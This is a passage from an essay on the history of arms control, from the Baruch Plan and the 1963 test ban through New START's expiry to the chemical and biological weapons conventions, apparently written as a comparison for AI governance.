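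Disagreement over the order of steps was therefore a serious obstacle, but resolving it would probably not have been enough to secure an agreement. The United States would not give up its bombs unless it could see what was happening inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin regarded that kind of access as a threat in itself, so no schedule could satisfy both. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that fewer causes would have been enough to produce it.

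If Stalin would have refused every serious offer, the plan's failure does not show that the Americans were wrong to begin with an institution. The case is therefore limited evidence about institutions, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI governance researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure.

### Whether a smaller agreement was available

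Some American officials had proposed starting with less. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, suggested three stages to Secretary of State James Byrnes. In the first, the United Nations would create an agency to spread basic scientific information and give scientists free access to one another's research. The second would add inspections and a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the third stage.

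Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, revised Bush's plan so that work on one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took their version to Moscow in December 1945. His draft at the conference left out key passages about stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. The conference produced an even smaller agreement, in which the three governments promised to support the creation of the Atomic Energy Commission.

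Stalin might well have agreed to Bush's first stage too, since he would have given up little and might have gained useful information. For the same reason, the Americans would have learned almost nothing from his agreement about whether he would keep a harder promise. The second stage would have raised the problem of foreign inspectors, and Bush, like Baruch, left American disarmament until last. His plan would have postponed the main dispute to 1947 or 1948, when relations were worse. Governments eventually created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects plants, but by then both sides had large arsenals.

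Another possibility was a no-first-use pledge, which would have let countries build and keep atomic bombs, but neither government proposed one in the Commission. The Soviet Union could have signed easily because it had no bomb, but the United States would probably have refused. American officials believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe as American forces went home, and would not give up their atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to the US Department of Energy's history *international control* (OSTI).

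Wallace came closest to offering a compromise. In his letter to Truman in July 1946, he proposed that the United States commit in advance to destroying its bombs at a fixed time, or once other countries had taken specified steps. The Soviet Union would still have opened its mines first, but the United States could no longer have decided alone when to destroy its bombs. This would have been a fairer version of a large agreement, but the United States never offered it. Truman dismissed Wallace in September after Wallace publicly criticised the government's policy towards the Soviet Union.

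## The 1963 test ban and the nuclear agreements that followed

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground tests legal and created no agency to check compliance. Over the next 47 years Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defences, abolish a class of missiles and cut their long-range arsenals, so people who favour small first steps often cite the treaty as their best example.

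### How the ban became partial

The three governments had set out to ban every test. They stopped testing in late 1958 and negotiated in Geneva, where they disagreed about what to settle first, as Washington and Moscow had over the Baruch Plan. Moscow wanted to agree on a treaty first and on verification afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Western governments wanted inspection in the treaty. ADST (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy, reports that they believed an agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later ones.

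Underground tests were hard to verify. Aircraft flying outside a country's borders can collect debris from an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground explosion sends out little except a tremor, and seismologists at the time often could not tell a small test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which condenses American records of the talks.

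In December 1962 Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. The Americans later lowered their demand to seven. Two governments that both wanted a full ban could probably have agreed on a number between three and seven, but when the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections.

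The negotiators turned to a narrower draft that the Americans and British had offered in August 1962. It left out underground tests, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each government could monitor the other kinds of test with its own aircraft and instruments, without entering another's territory. The negotiators finished in ten days. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on an accompanying non-aggression pact, and the United States gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in return for a clause that lets a party withdraw.

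By 1963 it had become easier to promise an end to atmospheric tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on them in September 1961, days after the Soviet Union announced that it was ending the testing moratorium. Moscow did not accept. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* lists 136 Soviet and 39 American explosions in the atmosphere or under water in 1961 and 1962. Both governments had probably learned much of what they wanted from such tests before they renounced them. The treaty still required a bigger change from the Soviet Union, which had carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1962, compared with 89 by the United States.

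### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate, and Khrushchev had some of his broadcast on Radio Moscow to save time. On 20 June 1963, about five weeks before negotiators finished the test ban, the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link between their capitals. The link began operating on 30 August.

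Leaders first made serious use of this hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area. Washington and Moscow modernised the link several times, and it became the usual model for later crisis channels, including the one for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

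The Cuban missile crisis may well have led to both the hotline and the test ban, but there is no sign that the hotline led to the ban. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy answered that they might now make real progress. But the crisis did not change what the two sides could agree on. The draft they eventually used had been written two months before the crisis, and nearly going to war did not persuade Khrushchev to admit inspectors.

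Khrushchev had another motive by the summer of 1963, because his quarrel with China had become public and a treaty with the West would isolate Beijing. Kennedy had also announced in June that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. This looks like the kind of unilateral concession that Osgood recommended, and it may have helped. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests the previous November.

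### Where the testing went

The next table adds up the yearly figures that the Acronym Institute took from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The figures include the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| Nuclear explosions, all countries | 1945–1963 | 1964–September 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 461 | 69 |
| Underground | 141 | 1,377 |
| Total | 602 | 1,446 |

France and China, which never signed the treaty, carried out all 69 of the later atmospheric tests. The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere but did not comply fully. The treaty also forbids any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, according to PNND, a network of legislators for nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground tests leaked into the air. Debris from some American and Soviet tests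 crossed borders, and each government accused the other of violations. Both kept testing underground, and the United States tested more often than before. It averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958, by the Association's figures.

The treaty therefore protected people's health without stopping the development of weapons. It may also have influenced states that had not joined. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. By then both could test underground, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have in 1963.

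Critics go further and argue that the treaty delayed a full ban by reducing fallout, which had upset the public most. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test had caused what the Nuclear Museum calls the worst radiological disaster in the country's history, and by the early 1960s parents were worrying about radioactive material in milk. The United Nations notes that underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, release negligible fallout when fully contained. The historian Paul Boyer argued in 1984 that American activism against nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because the treaty gave people the illusion that the danger had shrunk. He also blamed the Vietnam War, which gave protesters a more urgent cause.

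*30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, says instead that pressure for a complete ban continued. Some governments and campaigners did keep asking for one, but mass protest against tests faded, so Boyer's account seems right about the public. A full ban was not available in 1963, however, because Khrushchev had refused inspections and the United States would not sign without them. The decline in protest therefore doesn't show that the partial treaty prevented a full one.

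The damage probably came later, from a bargain inside the American government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and officials began preparing for larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate had voted. The limited treaty came with a promise of continued testing that the weapons laboratories could cite against a comprehensive ban.

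### The full ban of 1996

Eleven years passed before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a second restriction on tests. Their 1974 treaty banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not enter into force until 1990. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes a 1988 proposal by six states, including Mexico and Indonesia, to amend the 1963 treaty to ban tests in every environment. The amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain opposed it.

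The amendment had failed, but political change made a comprehensive test ban possible. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in 1994. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and when its members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, states without nuclear weapons obtained a commitment to finish the test ban by 1996. The expiry date gave these weaker parties influence they would not have had under a permanent treaty.

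India rejected the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, so the conference that had negotiated it could not adopt it by consensus, and supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 with the pen that Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Senate rejected it three years later.

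The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It had 179 parties by September 2026 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

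States have nevertheless almost stopped testing. They have carried out ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, by the Arms Control Association's count, and only North Korea has tested since 1998. The treaty has no legal force, but its organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors. Governments have chosen not to test, and they can reverse that choice. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis". A Russian minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), an Associated Press report.

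### What the later treaties owed to 1963

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, followed the test ban most quickly. The two governments had the outlines of an agreement by the end of 1963. Like the test ban, it required them to give up something they no longer valued much.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was far more demanding, at least for most of its members. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a device before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and all parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had hoped that a test ban would slow the spread of weapons, because a new nuclear state would want to test. But his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had started talks with allies about not transferring nuclear weapons in December 1962, before the test ban existed, and Khrushchev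 showed no interest in the subject during the test ban negotiations in Moscow.

Soviet interest in a non-proliferation treaty grew after China tested a bomb in October 1964 and after the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would have shared in. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which probably explains much of the test ban and most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test ban contributed to the later treaty by showing that the two governments could draft a text together and persuade others to join.

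In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for interceptors, later reduced to one, and an interim agreement froze missile launchers for five years. Neither side wanted an expensive race to build defences that the other could overwhelm with more missiles, and the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in launchers. Each side could now check compliance by using satellites to count the other's silos.

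Like the test ban, SALT I restricted only what each government could see from outside the other country. Moscow still refused inspectors, so negotiators would have had to do this even without the test ban as a precedent. The consequences were also similar. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads on each one, and both countries responded by fitting several warheads to a missile. The Soviet stock grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

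Soviet policy on inspection changed under Gorbachev. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both countries to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and let each send inspectors to the other's bases and station them outside a missile factory. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* gives some credit to the 1985 statement by Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement improved relations, but the two men's next summit broke down over American missile defence. They reached the INF Treaty after Gorbachev stopped making limits on that programme a condition. His wish to cut military spending explains the treaty much better than a test ban signed 24 years earlier does.

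From the INF Treaty onward, each treaty helped to produce the next. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, adopted and extended the INF Treaty's inspection methods, and New START simplified those of START I in 2010. Officers on both sides knew how to run an inspection visit, what data to exchange and which disputes would arise. But this sequence began a quarter of a century after the test ban, with a deep treaty that had intrusive inspection.

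### How the International Atomic Energy Agency became an inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a better example for supporters of gradual growth. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, after governments had given up on an authority that would own atomic plants. When it opened in 1957, its main task was to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy. It inspected only the small amount of material and equipment that passed through its own projects or that states chose to put under its supervision.

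The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) powers expanded in three stages. In the early 1960s it wrote inspection rules for small reactors and then for larger ones. The Soviet Union had obstructed this work as Western interference but began to support it around 1963, as it grew more worried about who else might get the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required every member without nuclear weapons to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which means accounting for the material and letting inspectors verify the accounts. The agency's work multiplied because governments needed to verify compliance with the new treaty and already had an organisation that could do it.

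Those inspections concentrated on material governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly on a site the agency visited regularly. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept it, and well over a hundred have.

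Practical habits and trained staff made each expansion easier, roughly as functionalists such as Mitrany would expect. But the pressure to expand came from fear of new nuclear states and from the failure in Iraq, with little coming from a good record of compliance. The agency's founders had also given it more authority than it used at first. Its 1956 statute gave inspectors access at all times to all relevant places, data and people where safeguards applied. Governments could later apply these powers to more of the world without writing a new charter. The IAEA therefore combines the two approaches, with a broad legal design and a small initial job.

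The International Atomic Energy Agency still cannot enforce compliance. It can only report a violator to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Promises not to strike first

States have also tried to limit the use of nuclear weapons through pledges alone. In the early 1970s the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers renounce nuclear attacks on each other. American officials feared that this would leave Western Europe exposed to the larger Soviet army, so they negotiated a weaker text. In the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War of June 1973, each side promised to avoid threatening or using force in ways that could endanger peace, and to consult the other urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. The agreement did not affect rights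 of self-defence or duties to allies.

Four months later, during another Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev warned that Soviet forces might intervene alone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. The two governments exchanged messages throughout the crisis, but they had done the same in 1967 without the agreement.

Brezhnev made a true no-first-use pledge, without asking for one in return, in a message to the UN General Assembly in June 1982. The Soviet Union gave up little by making it, because it expected to win a conventional war in Europe. NATO governments did not believe the pledge. Russia dropped it in its military doctrine of November 1993. Its army had shrunk and decayed, so it now needed the threat of first use, as NATO had. Russia gave up the promise once keeping it became a sacrifice, as had happened with the ban on attacks from balloons.

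China's pledge has lasted much longer. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first test, the Chinese government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. In 1994 it gave the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty for a mutual pledge, and it proposed negotiations again in 2024. Russia agreed to a bilateral version in 1994. The United States has always refused, mainly because it promises to defend allies who want it to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

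Inspectors can't verify a country's intentions, but its nuclear forces can make a pledge more or less believable. For decades China had a small arsenal and is thought to have stored its warheads away from its missiles, which would have made a first strike harder. This was better evidence of its intentions than its pledge not to strike first. That evidence is weakening as the arsenal grows, from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in early 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China may simply want to be sure that it could retaliate after an attack, which fits its pledge, but other governments can't tell this from the number of missiles.

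### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was the last treaty to cap their arsenals. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, and the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

New START's verification broke down years before its limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

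Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. Trump called New START a "bad deal" that Russia was violating, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, and an American official said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to an extension. The American argument is partly reasonable, since a cap negotiated for two rivals becomes harder to accept when a third is expanding its arsenal. But turning down the offer removed the cap on Russia without bringing China into negotiations.

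Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They repeated the 1985 sentence about nuclear war and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first,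 which may matter more than the statement.

The modest measures have lasted better than the caps. The United States and Russia still operate several Cold War arrangements for reducing risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. They notify each other of missile launches and run centres that exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used their centre to reassure Moscow that their heightened defences were not aimed at Russia. Governments can keep such arrangements through years of bad relations because they don't have to give up any weapons.

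Some treaties last even though they demand a lot of their members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty places heavy demands on states that could build a bomb, and nearly all of them have stayed in it, although its 2026 review conference ended without agreement. Many of those states have allies to protect them and inspectors to tell them what their neighbours are doing. New START had lost its inspectors, and neither the United States nor Russia had an outside protector when relations between them collapsed.

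The cuts have also outlasted the treaties that required them. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, roughly a tenth of the Soviet peak and an eighth of the American peak. Either could add warheads to its existing missiles fairly quickly, but rebuilding the arsenals of the 1980s would take many years and a great deal of money.

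## Chemical and biological weapons: from a no-first-use pledge to inspection

In 1925 governments signed a short treaty promising not to use chemical or biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. Governments later banned the weapons themselves in two treaties. The biological treaty of 1972 still has no inspectors, while the chemical treaty of 1993 has inspectors who visit military sites and civilian factories. Because the same pledge first covered both kinds of weapon, they are the closest thing in this history to a controlled comparison. The comparison is imperfect because germs are also easier to hide than gas.

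### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol began as an attempt to control trade. In May 1925 the United States asked a conference on the arms trade to ban exports of poison gas. States without a chemical industry objected that a ban would leave them without gas while their rivals could make their own. Delegates also had no good way to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that they concluded a trade ban would achieve little unless states also gave up using gas, so they wrote a ban on use instead. The Protocol does not cover ownership because the conference had no mandate to discuss disarmament.

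Late in the talks the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski persuaded the conference to cover germs as well. He warned that a country could produce them more cheaply than gas and "with absolute secrecy".

The Protocol takes up barely a page. Its parties accept a ban on using poisonous gases and similar materials in war, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and agree to be bound "as between themselves". That last phrase made the ban a contract, so a party could reply in kind if another party broke it, and could use gas against rebels or a state that had not joined. Many governments confirmed this in reservations when they ratified. Britain and the Soviet Union kept the right to retaliate, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1968). According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the reservations reduced the Protocol to a no-first-use agreement.

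The Protocol entered into force in February 1928. It had no means of verification, and nobody had the job of investigating a complaint.

### Who used gas and who did not

Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Protocol when Italy began using mustard gas in Ethiopia in December 1935. Ethiopian soldiers had no protective clothing and no gas of their own. Italy claimed a right of reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, although Ethiopia had not used gas.

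Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. It used gas in China from 1937, and its Unit 731 spread plague there and experimented on prisoners. The United States wanted data from the unit's commander and his colleagues, so in May 1947 American officials agreed not to use their statements as evidence of war crimes, according to cables quoted in CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*.

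In Europe, Germany and the Allies held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War but never used them in battle. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, a crime that a rule about weapons of war does not cover. Historians disagree about why the armies did not use gas against each other.

The argument for deterrence is that gas was used against Ethiopia and China, which could not reply with it, but not between Germany and Britain, which could each have gassed the other's cities. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military staff to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them partly because Germany would retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

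Deterrence is only part of the explanation. The United States was not a party to the Protocol, and Japan could hardly have gassed American cities. Yet President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and American forces did not use it against fortified Pacific islands where thousands of them died. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that decades of condemnation had made gas seem illegitimate. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), gives more weight to the armies, whose officers disliked gas and had prepared poorly for it. The Protocol may have encouraged this neglect, and a badly prepared army had more reason to fear retaliation. Law and deterrence could therefore have worked together in Europe. But only the lack of deterrence explains why restraint failed in Ethiopia, where the same law applied.

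Iraq and Iran were both parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol when Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops between 1983 and 1988. UN experts confirmed the attacks from 1984 onward, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no penalty. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in Iraq, killing thousands. Because the protocol was a promise between states, it did not clearly protect a state's own citizens.

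Zanders credits the Protocol with one practical result from this war, the legal basis for a 1987 UN procedure that lets the Secretary-General investigate alleged use. By then the pledge was 62 years old and Iraq had been using gas for four years.

### Why negotiators separated the two weapons

After 1945 governments discussed chemical and biological disarmament together but reached no agreement. In August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Armies had little experience with them and doubted their value on a battlefield, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep their large chemical stocks as a deterrent.

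President Richard Nixon made a biological weapons treaty, already easier to agree than a chemical one, easier still by renouncing biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stock over the next three years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that he ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. The official reasons included the weapons' unpredictability. The United States also had nuclear weapons and little to gain from legitimising a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy.

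The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, partly because they feared that a separate biological ban would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Henry Kissinger the same day, said that Moscow apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon, but the United States did not ratify it until nearly four years later.

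British ministers described the biological treaty as a first step. In Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Joseph Godber told Parliament that it was better to make progress on biological weapons first, and that he hoped an arrangement on chemical weapons would follow. The final text included a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

Agreement required a weaker text. Britain's draft had banned the use of biological weapons as well as their possession, and had provided for UN investigations of alleged use. The United States and the Soviet Union left out the ban on use and the investigations from the identical drafts they submitted in August 1971. The British delegate, Henry Hainworth, warned that the old reservations would survive, so a state could keep a legal right to retaliate with weapons it was not allowed to own. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted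 the loss of the ban on use, according to CBW Events.

France refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. Its delegate told the UN in November 1971 that the treaty could be "the first step towards a policy of disarmament without control". He argued that governments would ban weapons they were unlikely to use, and that the public would think disarmament was advancing while the real dangers remained. France passed its own law against biological weapons in 1972 and joined the convention only in 1984.

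### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. Unlike the promise in the Protocol, this one holds even if another state breaks it.

The ban covers germs and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. This definition is still useful because it applies to organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But it means that an inspector who found a tank of anthrax would have to work out what it was for.

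The convention created no inspectors or organisation, and did not require states to declare what they had. A party that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty was shallow for the United States, which had started destroying its stock at an arsenal in Arkansas in July 1971, before the text was finished. Complying would have required a deeper change from the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government broke the treaty.

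Instead the Soviet programme grew. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially for civilian research. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons and engineered strains to resist antibiotics.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to visit the city, and scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

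Some of this would probably have happened without the treaty, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades. Nixon had already given up the American weapons on his own, so the treaty did not disarm the United States. The treaty's clearest harm was that it gave the Soviet government a respectable cover. The Soviet Union was one of three states holding the treaty's official documents, and it cheated for nearly twenty years without any formal finding against it.

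### Attempts to add inspection

From 1987 some members voluntarily sent each other reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never did. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia let American and British teams visit some civilian sites but kept them out of its military laboratories. The visits ended in the mid-1990s.

In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding agreement to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2024), included "possible verification measures". Britain and other European states wanted powers like those of the new chemical treaty, while the United States, Japan, India and China resisted. By spring 2001 the group's chairman had a draft of about 200 pages that required states to declare relevant sites and allowed both visits to those sites and investigations of suspected violations.

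The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations ended that year. US officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters replied that a government would find it harder to run a large weapons programme if it had to explain its sites to inspectors. Both claims are reasonable, since a protocol of this kind might well have exposed a programme as big as Biopreparat and missed a small laboratory.

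In 2022 the members created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. At the group's August 2026 session, delegates agreed on most of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for technical cooperation. On verification, delegates were still deciding which subjects future discussions might cover, so even if they agreed on the full report, it would not establish inspections.

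The group's mandate expires after its last session, on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, called the mechanisms a first step towards a more solid institution and warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to consider moving the work to another forum, for which the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious candidate. Meanwhile, the range of things to inspect is growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel.

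### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1972 states promised to negotiate on chemical weapons, but they took twenty years to reach an agreement. The main dispute was over inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of almost any site at short notice, and some American officials probably expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Gorbachev accepted the principle in 1987. Western governments then began to worry about exposing their own secrets, and the final rules give an inspected state more protection than the American draft did.

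Other changes helped. Iraq's attacks had shown what gas could still do. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small reserve and a right to retaliate. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to use chemical weapons, even in reply to an attack. They must declare their stocks and production plants and destroy them under inspection. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check compliance.

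- Inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and confirm the quantities.
- They make routine visits to civilian plants. The strictest rules apply to chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and lighter ones to chemicals that industry makes in bulk.
- Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it can shield unrelated secrets. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

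No party is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may fear a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined. In 1925 countries without a chemical industry had rejected trade controls as unfair, but in the 1990s such controls gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. American companies helped write the inspection rules and pressed the Senate to ratify. Haas argues that organised groups of this kind push integration forward, and no comparable group pushed for biological inspection.

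On 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that states had destroyed all their declared stocks of chemical weapons, after the United States finished destroying its own. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine tenths of these stocks, which totalled 72,304.34 tonnes, and the OPCW had 193 member states (OPCW, 2023). The United States finished sixteen years after the original deadline of 2007.

The convention was not responsible for all of the destruction, since Congress had ordered most of the ageing American stock destroyed in 1985, before the convention existed. The convention's obligation mattered more for Russia, which had the largest stock and needed foreign money to destroy it. Inspection also helped both countries, because each could see that the other was really disarming.

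### Syria and the nerve agent attacks

The 72,304 tonnes include only weapons that governments declared. A news report in This is Beirut says some states are believed to keep secret reserves, and at least a few turned out to have done so.

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under a plan that Russia and the United States had agreed on. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

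Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. Its air force dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for the sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps produced a public record of who was responsible but did not stop the war or punish anyone for the attacks.

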